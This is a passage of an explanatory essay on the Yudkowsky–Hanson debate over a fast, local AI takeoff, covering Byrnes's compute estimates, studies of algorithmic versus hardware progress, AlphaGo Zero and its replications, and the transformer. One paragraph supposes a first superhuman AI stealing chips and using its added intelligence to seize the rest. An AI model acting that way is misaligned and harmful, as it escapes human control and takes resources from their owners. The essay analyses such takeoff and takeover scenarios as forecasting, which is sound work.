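10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals per second × 1 operation per signal = 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per second

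The Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs in 2023, performs 8.3 × 10¹³ operations per second, close to the top of this range. Byrnes gives a 75 percent probability that one PC with such a card could run a human-level AI at human speed, once people had spent about three years making the method efficient.

Byrnes thinks 10¹⁴ is a very cautious upper limit, because a program need not imitate the brain neuron by neuron. A laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but it would take far longer to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. He therefore reduces the requirement by a factor of perhaps 100, though he admits that he does not justify the number.

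Byrnes's estimate is low compared with others. He starts from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose ranges for signals and for operations per signal would allow up to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a median of 3 × 10¹⁷, for an AI that had to meet an easier standard than von Neumann's. By 2024, Byrnes was also less sure about memory. He had supposed that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information. People with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised thousands of books, persuaded him that 100 gigabytes was a safer limit. That is much more than the 16 gigabytes he had assumed for the PC, but he did not change his probabilities.

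Training a human brain takes surprisingly little computation. Raising a newborn to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about twenty times as much as one year of the engineer's work. At 10¹⁴ operations per second, twenty years comes to 6 × 10²² operations, about 1/300 of the 2 × 10²⁵ that OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Byrnes expects a larger difference, a factor of about 1,000.

One gaming card would still need 24 years for those 6 × 10²² operations, no faster than a human childhood. With Byrnes's hundredfold reduction, it would need about three months, so his claim that a single card is enough for training depends heavily on a number he does not defend. His broader claim depends on it less, because a small company could afford 300 cards, which could do the work in a month without any reduction if it divided evenly among them.

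A hardware overhang would make a takeoff faster, but it would not especially favour small teams. Large companies own far more chips, and if one card can run one human-level AI, a data centre can run a great many. Whether the takeoff stayed inside a small project would depend on who learned of the new design and when.

### Why there might be little warning

Byrnes thinks that a brain-like method could go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence in zero to two years, with 0 to 30 person-years of further research. *AI 2027*, a widely discussed scenario based on language models, allows millions of person-years for the same transition. Byrnes's forecast also doesn't depend on the AI improving itself. In Bostrom's terms, he expects recalcitrance to be so low that ordinary human effort is enough for a fast takeoff.

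Byrnes's main reason is that he thinks the core of intelligence is fairly simple, so little would remain to be done once a method based on it began to work. He also argues that a language model gets useful abilities early by imitating human text, while a brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself. Few people would notice or pay for a brain-like AI until it could do something that language models cannot, and by that point, he argues, it would have nearly everything it needed. Its makers could quickly add more artificial neurons, run it faster, and make copies that exchange what they learn. If they got stuck on a detail, they could look for the brain's solution in roughly 100,000 neuroscience papers, which would make much more sense once someone understood the basic method.

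He also expects the developers to have little reason to release an early version, so the public might see nothing until superintelligence had arrived. Training would be cheap, so the developers would not need revenue to buy more chips, and engineers could achieve more by improving the system than by turning it into a product.

In this scenario, Hanson's requirement that one project out-innovate the world largely no longer applies. The project needs one discovery and a few improvements, and the AI then learns the thousands of skills by itself. But Byrnes presents the claim of 0 to 30 person-years as a guess, and nobody has found the method it concerns.

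### Would a small team get there first?

Critics often ask why, if such a valuable method exists, nobody has found it. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear long after they became possible. He offers a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, and notes that nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize. The proof might turn out to be short. This is a fair reply to the claim that a simple method cannot have escaped notice, but it gives no reason to think that one has.

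The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks early versions would be inefficient and need huge computers. He expects someone with a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also thinks a simple core does not imply quick development. The essentials of modern language models would fit in a thirty-page guide, but they took years of research. Byrnes later discussed Greenblatt's comment on *Foom & Doom 1* in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

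Byrnes replies that he cannot think of anything specific that would let an AI become good enough to impress people but prevent it from becoming superintelligent, even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He also argues that people do far more tinkering on small computers than on giant ones, so a university group or a start-up could well find a method that makes much better use of compute. Yet in his 2023 estimate, the most likely way he could be badly wrong was that researchers would miss an important principle of the brain and make up for it with sheer computing power. Greenblatt expects something close to this, and it would give the advantage to whoever had the most chips.

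Another dispute is whether the computation needed to produce a human mind should include evolution as well as a single lifetime of learning. One commenter put the lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ operations, which cost roughly $200,000 in 2025. But evolution tested an immense number of brains before it arrived at ours, and if researchers have to repeat much of that search, it will take vastly more computation than the final training run. Byrnes accepts that evolution fine-tuned the brain to some extent, but he thinks a small team could reproduce the important settings by trial and error. The same commenter gave some weight to both the lifetime and evolution estimates, but less to evolution's because evolution is so wasteful. Unlike evolution, engineers can also study the finished brain.

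The way evolution works is another reason to doubt that a better design would arrive suddenly. Evolution keeps a change only if it is useful, or at least harmless, at the time. The brain's method therefore probably developed through a series of working versions, and AI versions of those stages might also be useful and give the world some warning. When a commenter raised this point, someone replied that people copying a finished machine may add its parts in a different order. For example, someone copying a modern steam engine piece by piece could have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. Byrnes's own answer is that partial versions might well work, but nobody would care because they would be worse than language models.

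Hanson's argument suggests that large companies would notice a promising method and copy it. Byrnes's own account makes this quite likely, because he expects the important ideas to come from researchers who publish papers and code about small experimental systems. He estimates that tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence once the method was known. If only 30 person-years of work remained, a company with a thousand researchers could in principle finish it in eleven days.

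Byrnes thinks that the first such AI could still win, because power would help it gain more power. For example, the first AI to steal a large number of chips could use the extra intelligence to help it steal the rest. This would work only if its lead lasted longer than a rival needed to train its own system, which Byrnes puts at a couple of weeks. A team might have such a lead if it kept its method secret, but probably not if it had published the central idea.

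Finally, language models became remarkably general without anyone first working out how the cortex learns. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay from the blog Astral Codex Ten, traces them to a series of discoveries between the 1950s and 2024, including the transformer, the architecture most of them use. Byrnes replies that language models get their abilities from human text and will never be able, for example, to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. He expected them to remain research aids, like search engines and programming tools. That prediction was bold in 2025 and looked less safe by 2026, when AI companies were reporting that their models sped up their own research.

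He finds some support for his view in the history of language models. He estimates that improvements to the core learning method reduced the compute needed for training by less than a factor of ten between 2018 and early 2026, not counting the transformer itself and the choice of good settings for it. He tentatively concludes that once researchers have a good method, they soon get close to the best it can do, so a new method would not need decades of small refinements. He calls this weak evidence, and he has never trained a language model.

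Even if a brain-like method is much better, language models could affect who finds it. Greenblatt expects developers to combine early versions with the models they already have, which would favour established companies. Byrnes doubts this would work well, because copying what people say could get in the way of understanding it. Companies could also use language models to search for the new method. Byrnes thinks people will find it rather than language models, though he says this hardly matters to him because he is worried about what happens afterwards. It does matter a good deal for whether an explosion would be local, because a discovery made by AIs would most likely belong to a company that could already run a very large number of them.

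## Older computing problems: hardware gains against algorithm gains

Hanson's claim that hardware drives software innovation rests mostly on *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a survey of long-studied computing problems such as playing chess and factoring large numbers. Grace (2013) estimated how much of the progress on these problems came from faster computers and how much from better algorithms. She concluded that the gains from algorithms were 50 to 100 percent as large as those from hardware, which makes them between a third and a half of the total, counted in doublings.

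### How Grace separated the two

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of better software is to run old and new programs on the same computer. Competition organisers do this for satisfiability problems, which ask whether a logical formula's variables can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Grace compared the best times on 189 problems that came up in two successive competitions between 2007 and 2011. On average, a problem took 35 percent less time after two years, so speed doubled about every three years. But some problems took almost as long as before, and others took a tiny fraction of the time. Progress was nearly three times as fast in the second two years as in the first, and a small hardware change in 2011 probably can't explain the difference.

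Grace estimated how much better algorithms improved chess programs by subtracting hardware's contribution from the total gain. The programs gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades. A player rated 100 points above an opponent scores roughly 64 percent on average. Players' rule of thumb was that doubling a processor's speed adds 60 Elo points, so if speed doubles every two years, hardware accounts for 30 of the 50 points gained each year. Other evidence suggested that hardware had a much smaller effect, so Grace's estimate that it contributed about half the gain is very rough.

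| Domain | Progress | Part due to hardware | Smooth or lumpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | 19% less time per year on industrial and handcrafted problems | Almost none (similar machines) | Very uneven between problems and years |
| Games | Chess: 50 Elo points a year. Go: one handicap stone a year | About half | Chess smooth until a jump in 2008; Go steady over several years, jumpy from year to year |
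| Factoring | Record grew by 5.5 digits a year, to 222 digits | Unclear; computing time per record rose about 10,000-fold after 1990 | Fairly steady |
| Physics simulation | Exponential gains in effective speed | About half | Unclear |
| Operations research | Some planning software doubled in speed every year | None (same machines) | Some versions brought five times as much progress as others |
| Machine learning | Accuracy rose ever more slowly on many tasks | Not separated | Mostly gradual, with a jump in image recognition |

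The jump in image recognition came in 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton's team got 15 percent of a test's images wrong while everyone else got about 25 percent wrong. In an email that Grace quotes, Yann LeCun wrote that the team had used an old convolutional design of his. Their advantage was a very efficient program for graphics chips, which could train a network in about a week on one machine. They then spent eight months trying tricks and settings. One team leapt ahead, but it did so with an old architecture, newly cheap hardware and many small adjustments, which is very close to how Hanson thinks software improves.

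### From similar rates to a cause

Hanson discussed a draft of Grace's survey in a blog post, *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*. He found it odd that both improve at about the same remarkable speed, since huge companies make computer chips while many small "artisans" who copy one another make algorithms. Perhaps all digital technologies improve quickly, or better programming tools help both, or better algorithms are a hidden cause of the progress in chips. Hanson preferred a fourth explanation, that there are always plenty of decent ideas for algorithms but researchers can't explore most of them until hardware gets cheaper.

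In the post, Hanson offered the idea that hardware progress drives algorithm progress as a hypothesis, and he invited alternatives. By 2016 he was more confident. In the passage from *The Age of Em* that Muehlhauser reprints, Hanson writes that algorithm progress "seems driven by hardware progress" and cites only Grace. Grace had estimated the size of the two gains but had not tested whether one caused the other.

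Similar rates of improvement can also produce very different total gains. One of Hanson's examples is a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster after 15 years. Processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms a factor of 43,000. That is about 10 doublings for processors and 15 for algorithms, so the rates are within a factor of two, as Hanson says, but the speed-up from algorithms was 43 times as large.

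### Algorithms that wait for hardware

A few days later, Hanson suggested another way hardware could drive software. People might already know a better algorithm but be unable to benefit from it on small computers. For example, one algorithm might need *n*² steps to solve a problem of size *n*, while a better one needs 50 × *n* × log₂(*n*) steps, where the factor of 50 is overhead.

| Problem size *n* | Simple algorithm: *n*² | Clever algorithm: 50·*n*·log₂(*n*) | Result |
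|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 33,000 | Simple one is 3 times faster |
| 100,000 | 10 billion | 83 million | Clever one is 120 times faster |
| 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | 1 billion | Clever one is 1,000 times faster |

If a computer can manage only 10,000 steps in the time available, the simple algorithm can solve problems of size 100, but the clever one can't. On a computer a million times faster, the simple algorithm can solve problems of size 100,000, but the clever one solves them 120 times faster. Everyone will switch to the clever algorithm, and a survey will show a 120-fold gain from algorithms, although nobody has invented anything in the meantime. Hardware speed has doubled 20 times, and software efficiency appears to have doubled 7 times because faster hardware made an old algorithm worth using.

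In the example, the overhead matters less on larger problems and the better scaling matters more. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, provide some evidence on both effects. They took 113 important problems from 57 textbooks and traced the algorithms for each through more than 1,100 research papers. They counted an algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly as the problem got larger.

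Algorithms had improved faster than hardware for 18 percent of the problems at a problem size of one thousand, 30 percent at one million and 43 percent at one billion. Better scaling therefore becomes more valuable as computers take on larger problems. Overhead seems less important. Sherry and Thompson could count the steps of the first and latest algorithms for 65 percent of the problems, and the latest ones did not generally have more overhead. Some methods of multiplying large tables of numbers are extreme exceptions, with so much overhead that, as far as the two researchers know, nobody has ever used them.

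Grace's satisfiability data fit this too. Performance improved by 24 percent a year on problems that initially took over 100 seconds, and by 9 percent a year on those that took less than a second.

If hardware only determines when an algorithm becomes useful, somebody still has to find the algorithm. A project that found several first could get a large gain from computers it already owned. Hanson's argument is stronger if the good ideas are already public, because then everyone can adopt them at the same time.

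### Is there a coincidence to explain?

Progress varied greatly across Sherry and Thompson's wider sample of problems. Just under half saw little or no improvement, while 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average. Ho and colleagues report that algorithmic gains in many fields, including neural networks, are often equivalent to doubling the available compute every one to two years, but that some fields stagnate.

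As Grace warned, her fields may look alike partly because people notice and measure fields that are improving. Her physics examples came from a report written to argue for large-scale simulation, and planning software had attracted attention because it improved so much. Sherry and Thompson make the same complaint about a 2010 report to the American president, which based a general conclusion about algorithms on planning software alone.

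(The comparison isn't perfect. Sherry and Thompson count mathematical steps, but a program can also get faster because someone writes it better.)

Another possibility is that when a problem becomes valuable, companies hire more programmers to work on it and also buy more computers. Both kinds of progress then speed up, although neither causes the other. Grace had little data on how many people worked on each problem, so she could not rule this out. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) describes a related difficulty with language models. If developers decide how much compute to use partly based on how good their algorithm is, a statistical comparison of finished models will give a biased estimate of algorithmic progress.

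The timing of discoveries offers a better test of Hanson's idea. In the 1970s, researchers improved the algorithms for 34 percent of the problems then known in Sherry and Thompson's sample. The share fell in later decades, while hardware kept improving enormously. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, puts the peak for parallel algorithms, which divide work among many processors, in the 1980s, long before ordinary PCs had several processor cores. Cheap hardware therefore doesn't seem to have enabled the discovery of these algorithms, though it probably determined when many of them became useful.

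Another likely cause of the decline after the 1970s is that fewer problems had room for algorithms that scale better. Li and colleagues cite work showing that about half of such problems already have algorithms that scale as well as is mathematically possible, so no researcher, however intelligent, can improve their scaling further. Accepting an approximate answer sometimes gets around this limit, but only about 20 percent of the 118 problems that Li and colleagues studied had benefited much from it. The gains were usually either negligible or enormous.

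### New programs on old computers

To compare hardware and software directly, one can give new programs old computers and old programs new ones. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, did this for satisfiability. They collected old computers from friends and colleagues, and ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on a PC from 1999 and a machine from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the number that at least one of the three solvers could handle:

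| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| **Old solvers** | 87 | 124 |
| **New solvers** | 124 | 198 |

By this measure, twenty years of hardware progress and twenty years of software progress each added 37 problems on their own to the number solved. Together they added 111, more than the sum of their separate gains. The new solvers on the old PC did slightly better on average than the old solvers on the new machine, solving 94 problems each against 80. The winner of a 2019 competition solved a surprisingly low 77 problems on the old PC, and the researchers suspect that its makers had tuned it for modern hardware.

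The experiment also provides some evidence that design matters. The computer scientist Donald Knuth had written versions of several methods in a uniform style, which makes them easier to compare. His version of an older method solved 6 problems on the old PC and 4 on the new machine, so better hardware did not help it. It reached 45 on the new machine when a program simplified the problems first. A newer method, which learns from its dead ends, solved 31 on the old PC and 98 on the new machine. Hanson wrote that he had never seen an architecture make a huge difference relative to other reasonable choices, but the newer method's design seems to have made one here.

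Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, studied the planning software from Grace's survey. Linear programming finds the best plan, such as how much of each product a factory should make, under a set of limits. In mixed-integer programming, some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft an airline buys. This makes problems much harder to solve. They first measured hardware gains by running old code on an old and a new computer. They then measured software gains by comparing the best available solvers of about 2001 with those of 2020 on the same modern machine.

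| | Hardware | Algorithms | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear** | 20 times faster | 9 times faster | 180 times |
| **Mixed-integer** | 20 times faster | 50 times faster | 1,000 times |

These averages leave out the most impressive progress. Of the 240 mixed-integer problems in Koch and colleagues' main test set, the old solvers could not solve 149 within a day, even on the modern machine, so those problems have no measurable speed-up. But developers had tuned the newer solvers on some of the test problems, which exaggerates their advantage.

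According to Koch and colleagues, problems almost always go from unsolvable to solvable because of better algorithms. Hardware and algorithms then both make the problem easier, and once it is easy, further gains come mostly from hardware. The share of progress credited to software therefore depends heavily on which problems are considered. This is awkward for Hanson, because an AI that could do something new would matter much more than one that did familiar tasks faster.

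Chess gives another example of unused potential in old machines. *Measuring hardware overhang* reports that the modern program Stockfish can play on a 1994 PC at the level of Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat the world champion in 1997. But Stockfish's developers tested their ideas on much faster computers, and nobody knows whether they could have written the program on machines from 1994.

### Many small steps and a few large ones

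The speed of mixed-integer solvers doubled about every 13 months for 21 years, a trend that Hernandez and Brown call surprisingly consistent. They attribute part of this consistency to averaging over many problems of varying difficulty. Most individual improvements were modest, such as ways of detecting symmetry or simplifying a problem before solving it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) concludes that no single technique explains the progress. Koch and colleagues add that one cannot properly divide the credit, because the techniques help and partly replace one another.

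*The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) describes one large jump, in which a single new version of a leading solver was almost ten times faster than the version before. Its developers had gone through the "theoretical backlog" of published ideas that nobody had yet put to good use in commercial software. This supports Hanson's belief that good ideas often already exist unused, but these ideas may have needed a good implementation rather than cheaper hardware.

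Progress in pure algorithms is much lumpier. Sherry and Thompson found an average of only 1.44 improvements per problem after the first algorithm, and some were gigantic. For example, computer scientists once needed an exponential number of steps to find the best arrangement of a certain kind of search tree. In 1971 Knuth reduced this to about *n*³ steps, and in the same year Hu and Tucker reduced it to roughly *n* × log(*n*), which is still the record for an exact solution.

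### How long leaders stayed ahead

Most of these studies follow the best program at each date, no matter who wrote it. The resulting curve would look the same whether one company had led for twenty years or the leader had changed every year. So we can't use Grace's figures to judge how easily one team could pull ahead, even if they show that overall progress was smooth.

Some other evidence suggests leads were short. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) compared satisfiability solvers from 2016 to 2020 on the same hardware. The best solvers hardly improved until 2018, but the middle-ranked solver of 2019 was better than the best solvers of 2016 to 2018, and the middle-ranked solver of 2020 was almost as good as the best of 2019. A typical competitor was therefore only about a year behind.

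Commercial solvers are a better test of secrecy than public competitions, because competitions encourage people to share their methods, while solver makers don't disclose everything they add. Even so, when Koch and other researchers tested the three main commercial solvers around 2010, all three had roughly the same average speed. On individual problems, the fastest could be up to 1,000 times as fast as the slowest, but each solver had different strengths. Secrecy also didn't stop some new companies from catching up within a few years. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* reports that several Chinese companies have entered the market since 2019 and that some of their products already rank among the best.

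A new version of the program Rybka produced the 2008 jump in chess ratings. By 2013 the top-rated program was Houdini, which one man wrote with a lot of help from ideas in open-source programs. Some people in the field believe that open-source programs sped up progress by making good ideas public, but Grace found no such acceleration in the ratings, which hardly rose between 2008 and 2013. Sharing ideas seems to have helped a newcomer overtake the leader without speeding up the field as a whole.

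All of this counts against a lasting lead for one team of human programmers. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a chess program or a planning solver doesn't write its own successor. Rybka stayed the same until its makers improved it, whereas a self-improving AI with a year's lead over a rival would have spent that year doing research.

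## AlphaGo Zero: one company, one simple design

Some programs can at least generate their own training data. In October 2017 Google's AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting with random moves. After three days it won all 100 games against the program that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence for his side of the dispute, while Hanson thought it showed very little.

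### How the programs learned

A Go player has roughly 250 possible moves at each turn, so a program cannot examine every continuation. Earlier programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which samples continuations and spends more time on moves that have turned out well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts that this method had stalled below professional strength. DeepMind's first AlphaGo added two neural networks, one to suggest good moves and one to estimate who was winning. The move-suggesting network learned from 30 million positions in expert games and then improved through self-play.

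AlphaGo Zero used no human games and had a single network for both jobs. It improved in a loop:

1. Before each move, the program searches ahead with the network's help. The search usually finds better moves than the network suggests on its own.
2. The program plays whole games against itself this way and records who won.
3. Training adjusts the network to suggest the moves that the search preferred and to predict the winner.
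4. The better network makes the next search stronger.

Training tries to make this error as small as possible:

error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here v is the result that the network predicted and z is the actual result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss). For each possible move, p is the probability that the network gave it and π is the probability that the search gave it. The first part shrinks as the network gets better at predicting results, and the second as its preferences come closer to those of the search. (A third term, which discourages memorising, is left out here.)

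This loop improved how the program played but not how it learned. Only DeepMind's researchers could change the network's design or the training procedure.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, rated DeepMind's programs in a tournament with five seconds per move. (TPUs are Google's own AI chips, and GPUs are graphics chips.)

| Program | Best-known result | Hardware when playing | Elo rating |
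|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat the European champion, October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

For comparison, the World Economic Forum (2017) put the best human player, Ke Jie, at about 3,700. A chart from DeepMind (2017) put Crazy Stone, an earlier program, at roughly 1,900, so the first AlphaGo was already about 1,200 points stronger than that program.

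### Design, learning method and compute

To measure the effect of architecture, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same set of self-play games. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's ordinary convolutional network with a residual network, which has shortcuts between its layers, added over 600 Elo points. Merging the separate policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. A player with a 600-point lead wins about 97 percent of games. Residual networks came from other researchers' published work on image recognition, so any other Go team could have tried them.

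One can very roughly convert these gains into compute. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, found that doubling the search made their version of the program about 200 points stronger. At that rate, a gain of 1,200 points would take six doublings, or 64 times as much search.

The learning method mattered too. Silver and colleagues trained the same kind of network on human games, and it predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. Most of the progress did not depend on discarding human knowledge, though, because AlphaGo Master, which used human games and hand-made features with essentially the same design and algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, already had more than three quarters of the Elo gain from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Zero.

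AlphaGo Zero needed far fewer chips to play than AlphaGo Lee, so better hardware during play cannot explain its advantage. It still relied heavily on search during games. Without it, the network was rated 3,055 Elo, more than 2,000 points below the full system.

Training took much more hardware. Tian and colleagues note that DeepMind did not disclose how many machines played the training games, but a rough estimate is possible. In three days the program played 4.9 million games against itself, taking about 0.4 seconds per move. If a game lasts 200 moves, that is about 12 years of play, so about 1,500 games must have been running at once. With four TPUs per game, DeepMind would have needed about 6,000 TPUs. This is close to the 5,000 it used to generate games for AlphaZero, a successor that reached the three-day program's level after eight hours of training.

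In Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*, David Silver, who led the work, said it showed that "algorithms matter much more" than people assume, compared with data and computation. The design did make a huge difference, but few organisations could have afforded the computers AlphaGo Zero learned on.

### What the two sides made of it

Yudkowsky understood Hanson to be saying that accumulated knowledge and specialised components from many companies would prevent a single project from making rapid gains. People had accumulated knowledge of Go for centuries, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed them without using any of it. DeepMind also had not needed a market of suppliers. He thought that if others could not build the same thing, it was because they lacked TPUs or DeepMind's expertise with existing ideas such as residual networks.

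He was also struck by how quickly Go programs had improved. Within about two years, they had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. They had done so without redesigning themselves, the mechanism he had emphasised in 2008. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against it.

Hanson replied that this fitted his view of innovation as mostly small improvements. A small, secretive team at one firm can often greatly improve one product, but a nation's progress is much steadier because it combines the work of many teams. A Go program has the scope of an ordinary software product, while a human-level AI would need abilities as broad as a nation's.

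Hanson also compared AlphaGo Zero's method to older general tools, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression. These are simple and far better than people at certain tasks. Architecture can matter a lot in a simple tool, but programmers solve most problems with complicated combinations of tools, in which details matter more. One reader objected that AlphaGo Zero had replaced a complicated combination with something simpler. Hanson answered that going from *N* simple tools to *N* + 1 was little evidence about whether simple tools would ever be enough.

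Yudkowsky had conceded that Go is a closed system. A program can be given the exact rules and play millions of games without interacting with the outside world, but it cannot learn to run a factory by practising on millions of factories. He expected Hanson's side to argue that the real world contains information which AIs cannot absorb quickly. He wanted people to write this assumption down and watch for evidence against it, because he thought the world would end if it was false.

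The method also worked beyond Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 against the chess program Stockfish, and won 90 out of 100 against a leading program for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The method is more general than a typical software product, but Go, chess and shogi are all board games in which both players can see everything.

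Hanson suggested that collecting data on many software projects would be a better test than arguing about one program. Researchers could then see whether some kinds of AI produce unusually large and general gains from small teams. He thought a local explosion was possible, but that the idea received more attention than its importance justified.

### How soon others caught up

Facebook began to reproduce AlphaGo Zero in early 2018 and released its program, ELF OpenGo, on 2 May, less than seven months after DeepMind's announcement. Tian and Zitnick (2018), in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*, report 14 wins and no losses against four of the world's top 30 players, and the final record was 20–0. ELF OpenGo also beat Leela Zero, the strongest public program at the time, by 198 games to 2. Leela Zero was an independent copy of DeepMind's method, and volunteers donated the GPU time to train it,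 according to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020). Tencent also built a version, PhoenixGo, and published the trained network, according to *Learning to Play* (2026).

Facebook trained its Go program to superhuman strength in nine days on 2,000 ordinary data-centre GPUs, so TPUs were not essential. The main obstacle was money, and Tian and colleagues say this much compute was out of reach for most researchers.

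DeepMind's lead was longer than seven months. It already had most of the method when AlphaGo Master played in January 2017, sixteen months before Facebook's release. For the first nine of those months, outsiders had no published description to copy. When DeepMind did publish, it released no code and left some settings unclear. Facebook claimed to have matched only DeepMind's smaller networks, not the one trained for 40 days. Because DeepMind published, we can't learn from this case how long it could have stayed ahead in secret.

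### Fifty times cheaper, in small steps

The next large gain came from outside DeepMind. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, presents KataGo, a program that overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days of training on about 27 GPUs. That is 1.4 GPU-years, compared with 74 for Facebook's program, a reduction of about 50 times. To see where the savings came from, Wu removed one technique at a time and measured how much longer KataGo needed to reach the same strength:

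| Technique | Training time without it |
|---|---|
| Search quickly on most moves and thoroughly on a few, to finish more games | 1.37 times as long |
| Make the search try unusual moves, but drop the bad ones from the training data | 1.25 times |
| Let the network take the whole board into account at once | 1.60 times |
| Also predict the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
| Also predict the score and who will own each point on the board | 1.65 times |
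| Give the network specific facts about Go positions | 1.55 times |

The six factors multiply to about 9.1. Even the largest accounts for less than a quarter of the doublings, so this part of the progress is what Hanson would expect. Wu suspects that 9.1 is too low, because some techniques became more useful later in training and his tests lasted only two days. Better engineering probably explains some of the rest of the 50-fold gain. Part of the gain may also reflect inefficiency in Facebook's program, since KataGo was only about ten times as efficient as Leela Zero.

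Human knowledge of Go proved useful again, since a general method could learn without it but learned faster with some. The last two techniques in the table are specific to Go and provide about two fifths of the measured doublings. KataGo's inputs include information about ladders, a kind of capture that can run across the whole board. Human beginners learn ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training and ELF OpenGo never fully mastered them.

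Wu was the sole author of the KataGo paper, but he took several of his ideas from other people's work, including an older Facebook Go program and research on image recognition. The chess program Houdini also included ideas from other people's work.

Hardware still mattered after training became more efficient. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that later, stronger KataGo networks took more than 15,000 GPU-days to train, about 29 times as many as the run that beat Facebook's program. Some of the techniques may also not transfer to other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) notes that a way of dividing compute that suits long Go games may not suit chess.

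### Who predicted better?

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay from about 2023, scores the predictions that the two men made between 2008 and 2013. It puts Hanson slightly ahead:

| Question | Better prediction |
|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky (no) |
| Will AI arrive before brain emulations? | Yudkowsky (yes) |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Hanson (yes) |
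| Do improvements to one system help others? | Hanson (yes) |
| Do algorithms matter much more than compute? | Hanson (no) |
| Can a good architecture do without human knowledge? | Too unclear to call |

On the last question, the essay counts AlphaGo Zero as some evidence for Yudkowsky. But DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II started from human games, and language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing. The general models of 2025 and 2026 still start that way. Developers then use reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and to a lesser extent self-play, to improve them at tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

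Some readers disagreed with the scores. One would have given the question about sharing to Yudkowsky, because companies mostly train each new language model from scratch. Others pointed out that one model can learn from another's output. Another commenter gave Yudkowsky a clear advantage on how general AI architectures would be and how soon powerful AI would come. The same commenter gave Hanson a clear advantage on the importance of compute, large investments and companies that sell their AI's output to the world.

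Yudkowsky later wrote that reality had turned out more extreme than his position in the debate, because such simple architectures became so general with more compute. The essay reports finding no clear prediction of this in the debate. Even if he deserves credit for predicting it, a simple design that needs vast compute helps a small project much less than the kind of insight he had in mind in 2008.

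## The transformer and gains that appear only at scale

Nearly all language models use one simple design, the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017. It replaced recurrent networks, mainly the LSTM (long short-term memory), and is the best modern candidate for an architecture that made a large difference. Experiments suggest that this switch accounts for most of the software progress in training language models between 2012 and 2023. They also suggest that the benefit grew with compute, so it went mainly to people who could afford a lot of hardware.

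### Reading all the words at once

An LSTM reads a text one word at a time. After each word it updates a memory of fixed size, which is all it keeps of the earlier text. Information from the first word must survive 999 updates to be of use at the thousandth. The updates also have to happen in order, because each starts from the result of the last. A chip with thousands of processors therefore can't work on all the words of a passage at once.

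A transformer keeps every earlier word available. For each word it calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with the keys of the words up to that point and turns the matches into weights:

weight of word *j* for word *i* = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ) ÷ sum of exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ) over all those words *m*

(The formula leaves out a scaling constant.) The network then multiplies each word's value by its weight and adds up the results. Researchers call this procedure attention. In "The cat slept because it was tired", the query for "it" should match the key for "cat", even if fifty words came between them.

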